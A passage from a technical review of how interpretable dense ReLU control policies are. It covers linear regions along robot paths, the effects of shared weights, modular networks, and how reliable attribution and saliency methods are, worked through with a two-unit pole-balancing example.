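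Qi and colleagues found that training can leave a network with far fewer regions than it started with, but the networks in which they saw this had failed to learn their task. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units to classify randomly labeled random points in a plane, and made the task harder by adding points. The networks started with about 1,150 regions. After 50,000 passes through the data, those trained on 500 points had about 4,200 regions, and those trained on 10,000 points had about 40. The networks with 40 regions had failed to separate the classes, so their low count doesn't show that they had found a simple solution.

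The size of the drop also depended on the training method. With 5,000 points and 10,000 passes, the Adam optimiser left 452 regions and plain gradient descent left 962. Qi and colleagues describe both as collapsed, which seems too strong for the second figure because it is only 16% below the starting count.

Neither of these 2026 studies tested a control policy. Wei and colleagues used artificial data and standard image datasets, and Qi and colleagues used artificial data with at most three features. Random labels are also a poor model of control, where similar states usually call for similar actions. For policies, the useful evidence comes from counting only the regions that a robot passes through.

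### The regions along a robot's path

A trajectory is a one-dimensional path through the state space, so the relevant results are those about lines. Cohan and colleagues initially guessed that training would pack more regions into the states a robot visits often, because smaller regions allow finer control. They trained policies for four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer) with proximal policy optimization (PPO), another widely used training algorithm. They used 18 policy sizes, from 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, and trained each size with five random seeds for two million steps. They chose sizes large enough to learn the tasks, although the walkers' final returns ranged from 683 to 6,066, so some walked badly.

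To count regions, they join each state to the next with a straight segment and find every point on it where a unit switches. In the two-unit pole policy, suppose the pole moves from θ = 0.2, ω = 0.1 to θ = 0.1, ω = 0.3, and let u be the fraction of the way along the segment. The sum inside h₁ stays at 0.5, so h₁ never switches. The sum inside h₂ is −0.2 + 0.3u, which reaches zero at u = 2/3, so the segment crosses one boundary there. In a deeper network, they work through one layer at a time. The switches in one layer cut the segment into pieces, and on each piece the next layer's sums are again linear in u, so each unit in that layer can switch at most once per piece.

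Dividing the total number of crossings in an episode by the number of units and the length of the path gives a density. Cohan and colleagues identify regions by activation pattern. Counting regions this way is nearly the same as counting linear functions, because most patterns in a typical network have different coefficients, as Hanin and Rolnick prove.

The guess was mostly wrong. Cohan and colleagues took a path produced by the fully trained HalfCheetah policy and counted the regions along it at each stage of training. The density rose gradually, by only about 50%. Density was similar across network sizes, to within about 30%, and slightly higher in deeper networks. Regions were about as dense along paths produced by random actions, so training doesn't seem to concentrate regions where the robot spends its time. They conclude that policies improve mainly by adjusting the functions they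 already have rather than by adding more along the path.

The results differ when the path comes from the policy at each stage of training. An untrained robot barely moves, so it crosses few boundaries in an episode. As it learns to run, its path through the state space gets longer, and the number of crossings rises steeply before levelling off. The density of crossings along the path falls because the path lengthens faster than the crossings increase. For a reader of explanations, the number of crossings per step matters more than the density, and by that measure explanations become shorter-lived as the robot learns, mainly because it moves more.

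HalfCheetah's policy also returned to regions it had already visited. Cohan and colleagues measured this by subtracting the number of distinct regions from the number of crossings. Repeat visits were common early in training, probably because the robot had explored little, and they continued later because running is cyclic.

Several checks suggest that these results aren't peculiar to PPO or to running:

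- With SAC, the density started high, dropped quickly and then rose again. By the end of training, the densities along trained and random paths were in the same range, as with PPO.
- In LunarLander, where the task is to land a spacecraft and nothing repeats, the density along the final path also rose gradually.
- The regions of the value network, PPO's counterpart to SAC's critic, developed in much the same way as the policy's.

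Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions, was the exception. Cohan and colleagues trained networks to imitate their HalfCheetah policies, using the same sizes and aiming for similar returns. The copies had much lower densities, which did not rise during training, so the task and network size together don't determine the number of regions. Explanations of a dense policy might therefore stay valid for longer if it were distilled from another dense policy. But the copies also started from a different kind of random weights, and Cohan and colleagues think this may account for part of the difference.

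The definition of density gives a rough rule for how long an explanation lasts:

crossings per step = density × number of units × distance moved per step.

The largest policy in Cohan and colleagues' PPO experiments had 192 units. If the density and the path stay the same, a policy with 2,048 units crosses about 11 times as many boundaries. Researchers often use policies this large when they train for performance, so explanations of those policies' decisions should stay valid for much less time than explanations of the policies that Cohan and colleagues studied.

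### A new function at almost every step

Wabartha and Pineau measured how often a trained SAC policy reuses a linear function. They chose Cheetah run, a task much like HalfCheetah, because its repetitive gait gives a policy many chances to do so. They ran the policy ten times for 1,000 steps each and recorded how many different functions it had applied up to each step. The count rose in nearly a straight line to about 950, so at most about 50 steps reused a function from earlier in the episode. The runs differed very little.

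Wabartha and Pineau call this policy small in their main text, but their appendix refers to the models from their main experiments, whose settings list two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The result probably depends on network size, because smaller networks reuse their functions more, though they also tend to earn lower returns.

A cyclic gait produces so little repetition because the regions are small and each stride brings the robot back to roughly the same posture and speed, not to exactly the same 17 numbers. In their digit classifiers, Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between 0.4/N and 1.5/N for N units. With 2,048 units, that would be between 0.0002 and 0.0007. Those networks had different inputs on a different scale, so the figures are only a loose guide to a running robot, but they suggest that two strides would have to match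 very closely for the policy to apply the same function in both.

The count of 950 can't be compared directly with the counts from Cohan and colleagues. Wabartha and Pineau look only at the states where the policy chose an action, so their count can't exceed 1,000 in 1,000 steps. Cohan and colleagues also count regions that the straight segments between those states pass through, even though the policy never acts there. If every segment crossed five boundaries, their total would be about 5,000, but the policy would still have applied at most 1,000 functions. A policy that alternated between two neighbouring regions would make 999 crossings with only two functions. The repeat visits that Cohan and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the near absence of reuse in Wabartha and Pineau's study, especially since the networks differ so much in size.

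Each of the 950 functions gives an exact explanation, but almost none applies to more than one decision. Each function has 102 coefficients, so a full account of one episode contains about 97,000 numbers, whereas a linear policy needs only 102 for all episodes. Wabartha and Pineau counted functions within each episode, so it isn't clear how many of the 950 would reappear in the next one, but the lack of reuse within an episode suggests that few would.

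How much this matters depends on the question. Suppose the robot stumbles at step 400, and an engineer wants to know why the knee motor pushed so hard. The local coefficients explain that exactly, even though the policy never uses them again. But if they show that the hip's speed contributed most of the torque, they don't prove that the policy generally relies on hip speed in this way, because it was probably using a different function at step 401. To check that, the engineer would have to compute the coefficients at many other steps and look for a pattern, which would be only a statistical summary of those steps.

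Checking a policy before anyone uses it is harder still. Wabartha and Pineau argue that a complete description of how a policy can respond has to list every linear function it might apply, and they call the SAC policy "highly uninterpretable" for this reason. That judgement is fair if the goal is a complete description. However, they also point out that the functions share weights, so the policy has not simply memorised 950 separate responses. Two functions count as distinct even if their coefficients differ only in the fifth decimal place. If the functions on either side of a boundary are nearly the same, the coefficients from one step could remain a good approximation for many steps after they stop being exact.

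## How do shared weights tie a dense policy's decisions together?

A dense policy's linear functions all come from one set of weights. When the robot's state crosses into another region, different units are active, but the weights stay the same.

### No weight belongs to one decision

In the two-unit pole policy, h₁ = max(0, 2θ + ω), h₂ = max(0, −θ + ω − 0.1), and the action is 3h₁ − 2h₂. If an engineer raises h₁'s weight on θ from 2 to 2.5, the coefficient of θ in the action rises from 6 to 7.5 where only h₁ is on, and from 8 to 9.5 where both units are on.

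Adjusting other weights only moves the side effect. In this network, the coefficients when both units are on always equal the sum of the coefficients for h₁ alone and h₂ alone: (6, 3) + (2, −2) = (8, 1). The engineer could restore the θ coefficient to 8 when both units are on by changing h₂'s weight on θ from −1 to −0.25, but the θ coefficient when only h₂ is on would then fall from 2 to 0.5.

The new weight of 2.5 also moves a boundary, because h₁ now switches on where 2.5θ + ω is positive. At θ = −0.1 and ω = 0.22, h₁ was on and is now off, so the coefficients there change from (8, 1) to (2, −2), although the action changes only from −0.38 to −0.44.

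A larger network can set more of its linear functions independently, but not all of them. A policy with 17 features, 6 motors and two hidden layers of 1,024 units has about 1.07 million weights and biases. Each of its linear functions consists of 108 numbers (102 coefficients and 6 constants), so the network can set at most about 10,000 functions independently. The policy that Wabartha and Pineau tested on Cheetah run applied about 950 functions in one episode. If few of them recur in later episodes, the total would pass 10,000 within a dozen episodes.

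The motors also share weights, since their commands all depend on the same hidden units. In Wabartha and Pineau's SAC policy, the same hidden layers also determine how much random noise the policy adds to its actions during training. An update meant only to change the amount of noise can therefore shift the mean action too.

### Training on one state changes others

In the state θ = 0.2, ω = 0.1, only h₁ is on and the action is 1.5. Suppose a training step needs to raise that action slightly. A small increase in h₁'s weight on θ raises the action by 0.6 times as much, compared with 0.3 times for its weight on ω and 0.5 times for the weight from h₁ to the action. The weights of h₂ have no effect because h₂ is off. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to these sensitivities. Changing the three weights from 2, 1 and 3 to about 2.09, 1.04 and 3.07 raises the action from 1.5 to 1.6.

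The same step raises the action at θ = 0.1, ω = 0.3 from 1.3 to 1.4, even though that state lies in another region and wasn't used in the update. At θ = −0.2, ω = 0.1, where only h₂ is on, the action doesn't change.

We can predict the size of these side effects by multiplying each weight's sensitivity at one state by its sensitivity at the other and adding the products. For the first two states, this gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Pairing the training state with itself also gives 0.70, which is why both actions rose by the same amount. This sum is called the neural tangent kernel. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses it to analyse policy churn, which is the change an update causes in the policy's actions at other states. Churn depends on the policy network's kernel and on how steeply the critic's estimate changes with the action.

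*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that a single gradient update typically changes the preferred action in about 10% of all states when the DQN algorithm learns Atari games. If the agent stored a separate entry for each state, an update would change only the entries for the states it trained on. The 10% figure doesn't transfer directly to robots. An Atari agent picks the action with the highest estimated return from a short list, so a tiny change in the estimates can flip its choice when two actions are nearly tied, whereas a motor torque would only shift slightly.

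Much of this churn may be unnecessary, but it isn't always harmful. In the Atari experiments, reducing it sometimes lowered performance, because the constant changes led the agent to try new actions. A network also generalises because an update for one state changes its output in others. A pole policy that learns to push harder at one lean will push harder at similar leans it has never encountered.

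### Does interdependence hide what the policy learned?

Wabartha and Pineau argue that shared weights make a dense policy hard to interpret. They chart which linear sub-policy their compact policy uses at each step of Cheetah run and find a repeating cycle that matches the robot's stride. A SAC policy runs with a similar cycle, but a chart of its linear functions would show a new function at nearly every step. They conclude that what SAC has learned is "hidden by the interdependence of its sub-policies."

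They are more cautious in an appendix, where they concede that sharing weights lets the policy generalise but call the mechanism obscure. They also say it is unclear how much updating one function affects the others.

The cycle seems to be missing because of how the chart labels the functions, not because the functions are interdependent. Each function gets its own label, so the chart can't show that two functions are similar. It would look the same if the 950 functions shared no weights. A plot of the 102 coefficients over time might well show the stride, since the robot keeps returning to similar postures. Shared weights make this more likely because they tend to make the functions similar.

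Because a dense policy's decisions share weights, an engineer who finds a bad coefficient can't trace it to one weight, or correct it without changing the policy elsewhere. Nor can a reader understand the policy by studying its weights one at a time. Sharing doesn't make the coefficients for a single decision any less exact, however.

### What changes at a boundary

How much the functions resemble each other depends partly on what happens when a single unit switches. Suppose unit j of the first hidden layer turns on. In V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, one diagonal entry of D₁ changes from 0 to 1. D₂ stays the same, because a unit's output is zero at its boundary and so nothing later in the network jumps. Therefore

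change in V = (column j of W₃D₂W₂) × (row j of W₁).

The column lists the unit's effect on each motor, and the row lists its weights on the features. For unit k of the second layer, the column comes from W₃ and the row from W₂D₁W₁. The column times the row is a rank-one matrix, so each motor's coefficients change by a multiple of that row. In the pole policy, turning h₂ on changes the coefficients by (2, −2). If h₂ also fed a second motor with a weight of 4, that motor's coefficients would change by (−4, 4), which is −2 times the first motor's change. With 17 features and 6 motors, the 23 numbers in the column and row determine all 102 coefficient changes.

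Kim and Kim (2018) prove in *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* that neighbouring regions normally differ by exactly one unit. They can differ by more when several units share the same boundary. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022), which presents an exact analysis tool for learned controllers, handles this case separately.

The change has rank one even in those cases, because a ReLU network's action is continuous. The two linear functions must agree everywhere on the boundary between them, so they can differ only in how they respond to movement across it. In the pole policy, h₂ switches where ω = θ + 0.1. If θ and ω both rise by 0.01, the state moves parallel to that line, and both (6, 3) and (8, 1) give an increase of 0.09. With 17 features, neighbouring functions respond identically to movement in 16 of 17 independent directions. This need not hold for Wabartha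 and Pineau's compact policies, because their actions can jump where one sub-policy takes over from another.

A rank-one change can be large, as (2, −2) is compared with (6, 3) in the two-unit network. In a wide network, each coefficient adds up the effects of hundreds of units, so one unit usually matters much less, but some boundaries matter far more than others. Kim and Kim prove that in large networks with random weights, the biggest changes occur when a unit in the narrowest layer switches. They also measured the changes along lines between images of the digits 4 and 9 in a trained classifier whose last and narrowest hidden layer had 50 units. Switches in that layer made up 7% of the total, but they changed the coefficients about five times as much, on average, as switches in the first two layers. Control policies often have hidden layers of equal width, so the result doesn't identify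 the important boundaries in a typical policy.

Small changes can also add up to a large one. Any matrix with six rows is a sum of six rank-one matrices, so after six crossings a policy with six motors could in principle have a completely different coefficient matrix. Immediately neighbouring functions are therefore likely to be similar, but the functions at step 400 and step 410 may not be.

### How different are the 950 functions?

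The count of 950 includes every difference, however slight. Hanin and Rolnick's proof that different activation patterns have different coefficients does not show how large the differences are. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that many of a dense network's functions may be unnecessary for performance.

A researcher could easily test this directly by recording V and the constant at every step of an episode, then using the function from step t to predict the actions at later steps. The number of steps before the error passes, say, 5% of a motor's range would measure how long an explanation remains useful after it stops being exact. A second test would group the 950 functions by similarity, replace each with its group's average, and check whether the robot still runs. If ten groups were enough, the policy would have roughly ten behaviours. If it took 500, the original count would be a fair description.

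Wabartha and Pineau count distinct functions without measuring how far apart they are, and in their main text, Cohan and colleagues count regions without comparing the regions' coefficients. The tests are easy enough to run that somebody may have tried them on another policy. A similar measurement exists for image classifiers, and it suggests that counts are a poor guide.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* that neighbouring regions in large networks may apply almost the same function. To measure how much a network bends, they follow a path between two inputs and add up the gap between the network's output and a straight line joining the outputs at the ends. They made these paths by shifting each of 1,024 training images around a small circle. Two networks with the same number of regions along a path can have very different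 total gaps.

The number of regions was at most weakly correlated with the bending. Across networks and training conditions, the rank correlation between the two lay between −0.15 and 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Training a ResNet18 without shifted and altered copies of its images made its function bend more on almost every path, but increased the number of regions on only about 3% of them. As Gamba and colleagues widened the network, the number of regions kept rising, while the bending peaked and then fell. The peak came at the width where the network could just fit all its training labels, a fifth of which were deliberately noisy. The regions in the widest networks were also more alike.

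The training method also affects a network's linear regions. In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) found that different optimisation techniques produced completely different regions in classifiers with similar accuracy.

If policies behave like these classifiers, a count of 950 in a network with 2,048 hidden units greatly overstates how varied the network's behaviour is. That seems more likely than not, but it is an extrapolation. A running robot has to respond to small changes in its posture, so its policy may need to bend more than a classifier, which can ignore small shifts of an image.

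### The case for near-independence

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, argue instead that different activation patterns use different weights, so the weights active in one region may overlap little with those active in another. The local functions would then be nearly independent, and training could fit each one separately, much as in linear regression. The data needed for each would depend on the number of coefficients in the local control law rather than on the size of the network.

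This is part of their explanation of why a four-legged robot can learn to walk from very little data. They recorded at most two five-second demonstrations per task, at 50 samples a second, and trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units. Plain imitation failed to produce a walk on the real robot. They then added a penalty that makes the change in the last hidden layer between two similar states line up with the change in the demonstrated actions. With it, the robot walked forwards, backwards and sideways, and coped with brick and grass.

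The walking results are impressive but provide little evidence of independence, because Zhang and colleagues never measure how much the active units and weights overlap between regions. Neighbouring regions share nearly all of them, since they differ in whether just one unit is on. For distant regions, the overlap depends on how many units are on. If an independently chosen half of the units is on in each of two states, then on average half of the units active in one state are also active in the other, as are a quarter of the active weights between hidden layers. If only a tenth of the units are on, those shares fall to a tenth and a hundredth. Near-independence is therefore plausible only for networks with very sparse activity.

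Their own networks are not a clean test either, because they use an activation function called ELU. When a unit's sum z is negative, ELU outputs eᶻ − 1 rather than zero, so no unit switches off completely and every weight has at least a slight effect on the actions in every state.

The small amount of data is arguably evidence against the network's local linear functions being independent. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the robot's state has 36 numbers, so fitting one linear function from scratch takes at least 37 samples. A five-second demonstration has 250, enough to fit six functions separately. They reply, in effect, that only a few moments in each stride, around the foot contacts, are critical. That could be right, but the network could also be able to walk because its local functions share weights, so each sample helps fit many of them.

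A policy wouldn't be easier to read if its functions at different steps were independent. If the functions at steps 400 and 401 had nothing in common, explaining one wouldn't help explain the other, and the only way to describe the policy would be to list the function at every step.

### Looking for separable parts

Even if single weights affect many decisions, a policy might still consist of larger parts with separate functions. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, looked for such parts in policies trained with standard methods. They ran a policy's network on a chosen set of states, linked units whose activations rose and fell together, and divided the graph into communities of strongly linked units. Comparing the communities for two sets of states shows whether the network is organised differently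 for each.

One dense policy drove a simulated taxi that had to deliver passengers before it ran out of fuel. Its communities of correlated units stayed mostly the same across situations. The communities for states on the way to finishing one job overlapped by about 97% with those for finishing two. The overlap between critical states, where the choice of action mattered a lot, and states where it didn't was about 93%, and in a cleaning-robot task it was 95%. This fits the idea that the same parts of a dense network handle most situations. However, some of the sets of states were tiny (12 for the first job and 22 critical states), which makes correlations between hundreds of units unreliable.

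Gross and Spieker also rank the input features by how central they are in the graph. For finishing two jobs, the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs ranked highest. When they cut the connections from those inputs, the probability of finishing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, the same as choosing randomly among the four destinations. Cutting low-ranked inputs as well would have made a useful comparison. The ranking applies to a whole set of states, so it doesn't explain why the taxi turned left at a particular corner.

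Training can also build separable parts into a network. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle assign each unit a position in a plane and penalise weights according to their size and the distance they span. They also swap units' positions during training when this shortens strong connections. They test the method on networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, in small grid worlds where an agent has to reach a goal or a key.

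The networks split into modules that each handled movement along one axis. Soligo and colleagues tested this by disabling one module at a time, setting all its weights to −50, and counting the agent's actions over 10,000 episodes. Disabling one module cut forward and backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional grid, and disabling another cut up and down moves by 95% in the key task. In a network with a weaker penalty, the modules were less clearly separated, and the reductions were 91% for one module and 42% for the other.

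When the modules first appeared, the return had dropped by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle-avoidance tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. The networks had also lost around 90% or more of their parameters. These tasks are far simpler than controlling a legged robot, so it isn't clear how much the same separation would reduce the return there.

These experiments measure average behaviour over many episodes, but fully separating the modules would also help explain single decisions. If no path connects the goal's vertical position to the score for moving left, that input has a coefficient of exactly zero for that score in every state, so a reader could rule it out without computing anything. The modules became fully independent under a strong penalty in the obstacle tasks, but in the key task both still used the input that identifies the correct key, which the agent needs whichever way it moves.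 Within a module, the remaining coefficients still change from state to state, so the reader has to compute them for each decision.

Gradient routing instead directly controls which weights learn from which data by blocking some gradients during training. Soligo and colleagues note that the designer must decide in advance which parts of the network should learn what, whereas their penalty lets the modules emerge.

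Soligo and colleagues also trained an agent to play Pong, where the penalty produced a single sparse module. The sparse network was still useful because it kept strong connections from the opponent's position. The opponent in this game follows the ball, so the agent learned to use the opponent's position as a cue and would have played badly against one that moved differently. Retraining without that input fixed the weakness but slightly reduced performance. The connections showed what the policy relied on in general, but measuring how much the opponent's position affected a particular move would still have required the local coefficients for that moment.

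## How reliable are attribution methods applied to dense policies?

A dense policy's local coefficients are exact, but they hold only inside the current linear region, and part of the action comes from a constant that belongs to no feature. Attribution methods are meant to give a more complete account by assigning each feature a number for its share of the decision. Most come from research on classifiers, and researchers apply them to policies largely unchanged.

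### How the main methods work

For a ReLU policy, gradient times input is just the contribution defined earlier, a feature's local coefficient times its value.

Integrated gradients compares the current state x with a baseline state x⁰. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the current state, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

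attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the line from x⁰ to x),

where f is the action. Software usually approximates the average from a few points on the line. For a ReLU policy the average can be exact, because the gradient changes only where the line crosses a boundary, and those crossings are easy to find.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the features are the players. They join in some order, and each one gets credit for the change in the action when it joins. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders:

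φᵢ = sum over all sets C without i of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

where n is the number of features and v(C) is the action when the policy knows only the features in C. A network can't run with inputs missing, so v needs a rule for filling them in. One option is to use baseline values. SHAP, the most popular version, averages over values from a dataset. With 17 features there are 131,072 sets, so software usually samples them.

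LIME makes many randomly changed copies of the input, runs the network on each one, and fits a linear model that approximates the network's outputs. The model's coefficients are the explanation.

Perturbation saliency alters one part of the input at a time and measures how much the output changes. For images, the result is a heatmap called a saliency map.

### One decision, several answers

The two-unit pole policy from earlier has hidden units h₁ = max(0, 2θ + ω) and h₂ = max(0, −θ + ω − 0.1), and its action is 3h₁ − 2h₂. The action is 1.3 at θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, and 0 at the baseline, where the pole is upright and motionless.

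Gradient times input gives the contributions found earlier: 0.8 for θ and 0.3 for ω, with 0.2 left to the constant.

Integrated gradients averages the coefficients along the line from the baseline to the input. This line crosses h₂'s boundary halfway, so the coefficients (6, 3) on the first half and (8, 1) on the second average to (7, 2). The attributions are 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 for θ and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for ω.

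With two features, Shapley values average over only two orders. If θ is added first, the action goes from 0 to 0.6, and adding ω then raises it to 1.3. If ω is added first, the action goes from 0 to 0.5, and adding θ then raises it to 1.3. So θ contributes 0.6 in one order and 0.8 in the other, for an average of 0.7, while ω contributes 0.7 and 0.5, for an average of 0.6.

A simple perturbation test sets one feature to zero and leaves the other unchanged. Setting θ to zero lowers the action by 0.8, and setting ω to zero lowers it by 0.7.

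| Method | θ | ω | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Setting one feature to zero | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Gradient times input attributes less than half as much to ω as to θ, whereas the next two methods attribute nearly equal amounts to both. The results differ because gradient times input uses the coefficients of one region, while the other two methods average over several. Averaging also removes the constant, because a method that follows the change from the baseline can attribute the effect of h₂ switching to the features that caused it.

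Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here by coincidence. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.5, integrated gradients assigns 0.75 to each feature, but the Shapley values are 0.7 and 0.8. LIME's result depends on how widely it samples. If all its samples stay within the current region, it recovers the coefficients (8, 1). If it draws them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature, some fall outside the region, and the best fit is about (7.4, 1.4).

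All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The coefficient 8 is the rate at which the force changes if the pole leans slightly more. Explaining why the force is 1.3 rather than 0 requires splitting the whole change from the baseline among the inputs, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that. An input's share of this change can be misleading if it is read as the effect of a small change in that input. For example, at θ = −0.2 and ω = 0.1, the Shapley value of ω is +0.05, which seems to imply that raising ω would increase the force. But only h₂ is on in that state, so raising ω lowers the force at a rate of 2 per unit. Integrated gradients assigns ω a value of −0.13 in the same state, so the two methods disagree even on the sign.

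### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover gradient times input, which isn't complete because it leaves out the constant.

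Suppose a user sees only the attributions and wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds when one feature moves within some distance of its current value. The output might rise or fall, for example. Let specificity be the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

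specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which a user could match by flipping a coin.

With a single feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) − f(x⁰), whatever the function does between x⁰ and x. The function can therefore rise or fall steeply at x and still have any attribution, provided it changes enough elsewhere to compensate. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same is true with many features, so that for any behaviour near x and any attribution, some model has both.

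The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value, with some of the baseline lying outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour near x with two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of ordinary size meet this second condition. Purely linear policies don't, and all the common methods recover them correctly.

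This worst-case result shows that attributions come with no guarantee, not that they usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add two kinds of evidence about typical cases. They prove that for curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time under mild conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. On 20 examples per network, they tested whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range.

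SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Robot policies that read joint angles and speeds are more like the tabular case than the image case, which is mildly encouraging for gradients. But the tabular networks were small, and none of the networks tested was a control policy. In a large policy with tightly packed regions, changing a feature by 10% of its range could cross many region boundaries.

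The theorems leave several things possible. For small enough changes, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the right answer wherever it exists. For larger ones, the user can change the feature and run the model again. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ, then n random queries detect it with probability at least

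1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

with no false alarms. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 queries give a sensitivity above 90%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this wouldn't scale to all 17 features of a running robot.

When only one feature varies, someone who has a ReLU policy's weights can do better than random queries. The action is then a chain of straight segments, and the method Cohan and colleagues use to count crossings would find all of them. The result is a graph of the motor's command against, for example, the knee angle, with everything else held fixed. The graph takes longer to read than a single attribution, but it is exact over the whole range.

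*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributing to whole groups can succeed. For a legged robot, this would mean reporting one number for the hip and knee together, much as the two angle sensors on the cart made sense only when added up.

### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Most tests of attribution on reinforcement learning agents use Atari games, where the input is an image. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They blur a small patch of the current frame, run the network on the altered frame, and compute half the squared change in its action scores. Repeating this across the frame gives a saliency map for the policy, and applying the same procedure to the critic's estimate gives a second map.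 They chose blurring because it mainly makes an object's position less certain, whereas a grey square would add edges and colours that the network might react to.

The formula squares the changes and adds them over all actions, so the map doesn't show whether a patch favored or opposed the chosen action. On a robot, the same formula would combine the changes for all the motors into one score.

In Pong, the maps suggested that an agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time attended to its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball, while it set up its winning shot. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it had memorised a sequence that works against this predictable opponent. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks, the critic's map lit up where the agent was about to dig a tunnel through the wall.

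Greydanus and colleagues also trained agents on frames with "hint pixels" that encoded an expert's move, to see whether the maps would expose agents that relied on the hint. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues could check a map against a known answer, because they had planted the answer.

Puri and colleagues introduced SARFA, a perturbation method designed for reinforcement learning agents, in 2020. They tested whether its saliency maps helped people solve chess puzzles, and compared the highlighted pieces with those that experts considered important. But agreement with experts doesn't measure whether a map reflects the agent's own reasoning, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. An agent could play a good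 move for reasons no expert shares.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence.

They then tested three such claims themselves, using a version of Atari in which an experimenter can move objects and change the score. The altered frames therefore still show a possible state of the game, unlike frames with a blurred patch.

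The first claim was that a Breakout agent learns to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright on the saliency map wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel faded with shifts in one direction and brightened with shifts in the other. Mirroring the whole scene didn't restore the original pattern.

The second concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. They reset the score, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down, and ran 50 samples of each. The agent's rewards changed, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. Correlations between the two changes ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

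The third claim was that the Amidar agent attends more to enemies as they approach. Across five enemies, the correlations between distance and brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues rightly conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their experiments, though, cast more doubt on how people interpret the maps than on the maps themselves. The Breakout map may have accurately shown a network responding to tunnels in one part of the screen and not in another. In Amidar, the map highlighted the score, and changing the score did affect the agent's performance, so the map correctly identified the score as important. But it couldn't show how the agent used the score. A policy with physical features avoids some of this problem, since nobody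 has to guess whether a patch of pixels represents a tunnel. But inferring from a large attribution for hip speed that the robot uses hip speed to keep its balance still requires the same kind of test.

### Later benchmarks

Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods, including LIME, SARFA and the blurring method, on agents trained for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each game. They first replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a saliency map describes what the network learned, it should change a lot when the weights are randomized. The blurring method's maps depended much less on the output layer than those of a similar method that covers patches of the image. This is worrying because the output layer turns the network's internal features into scores for actions.

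Huber and colleagues' second test started from a fully obscured frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, beginning with the brightest in the saliency map, to see how quickly the agent's original preference returned. A method's score depended considerably on whether they measured the agent's preference for its action or its estimate of how good the state was. The perturbation methods also have settings to tune, and the researchers tried 4,918 combinations to give each method a fair chance. An engineer who picks the settings that produce the most sensible-looking map lacks the safeguard of this kind of testing.

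*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) argues that perturbing one patch at a time misses joint effects. The pole policy has a small version of this problem, where the two single-feature effects, 0.8 and 0.7, add up to more than the action.

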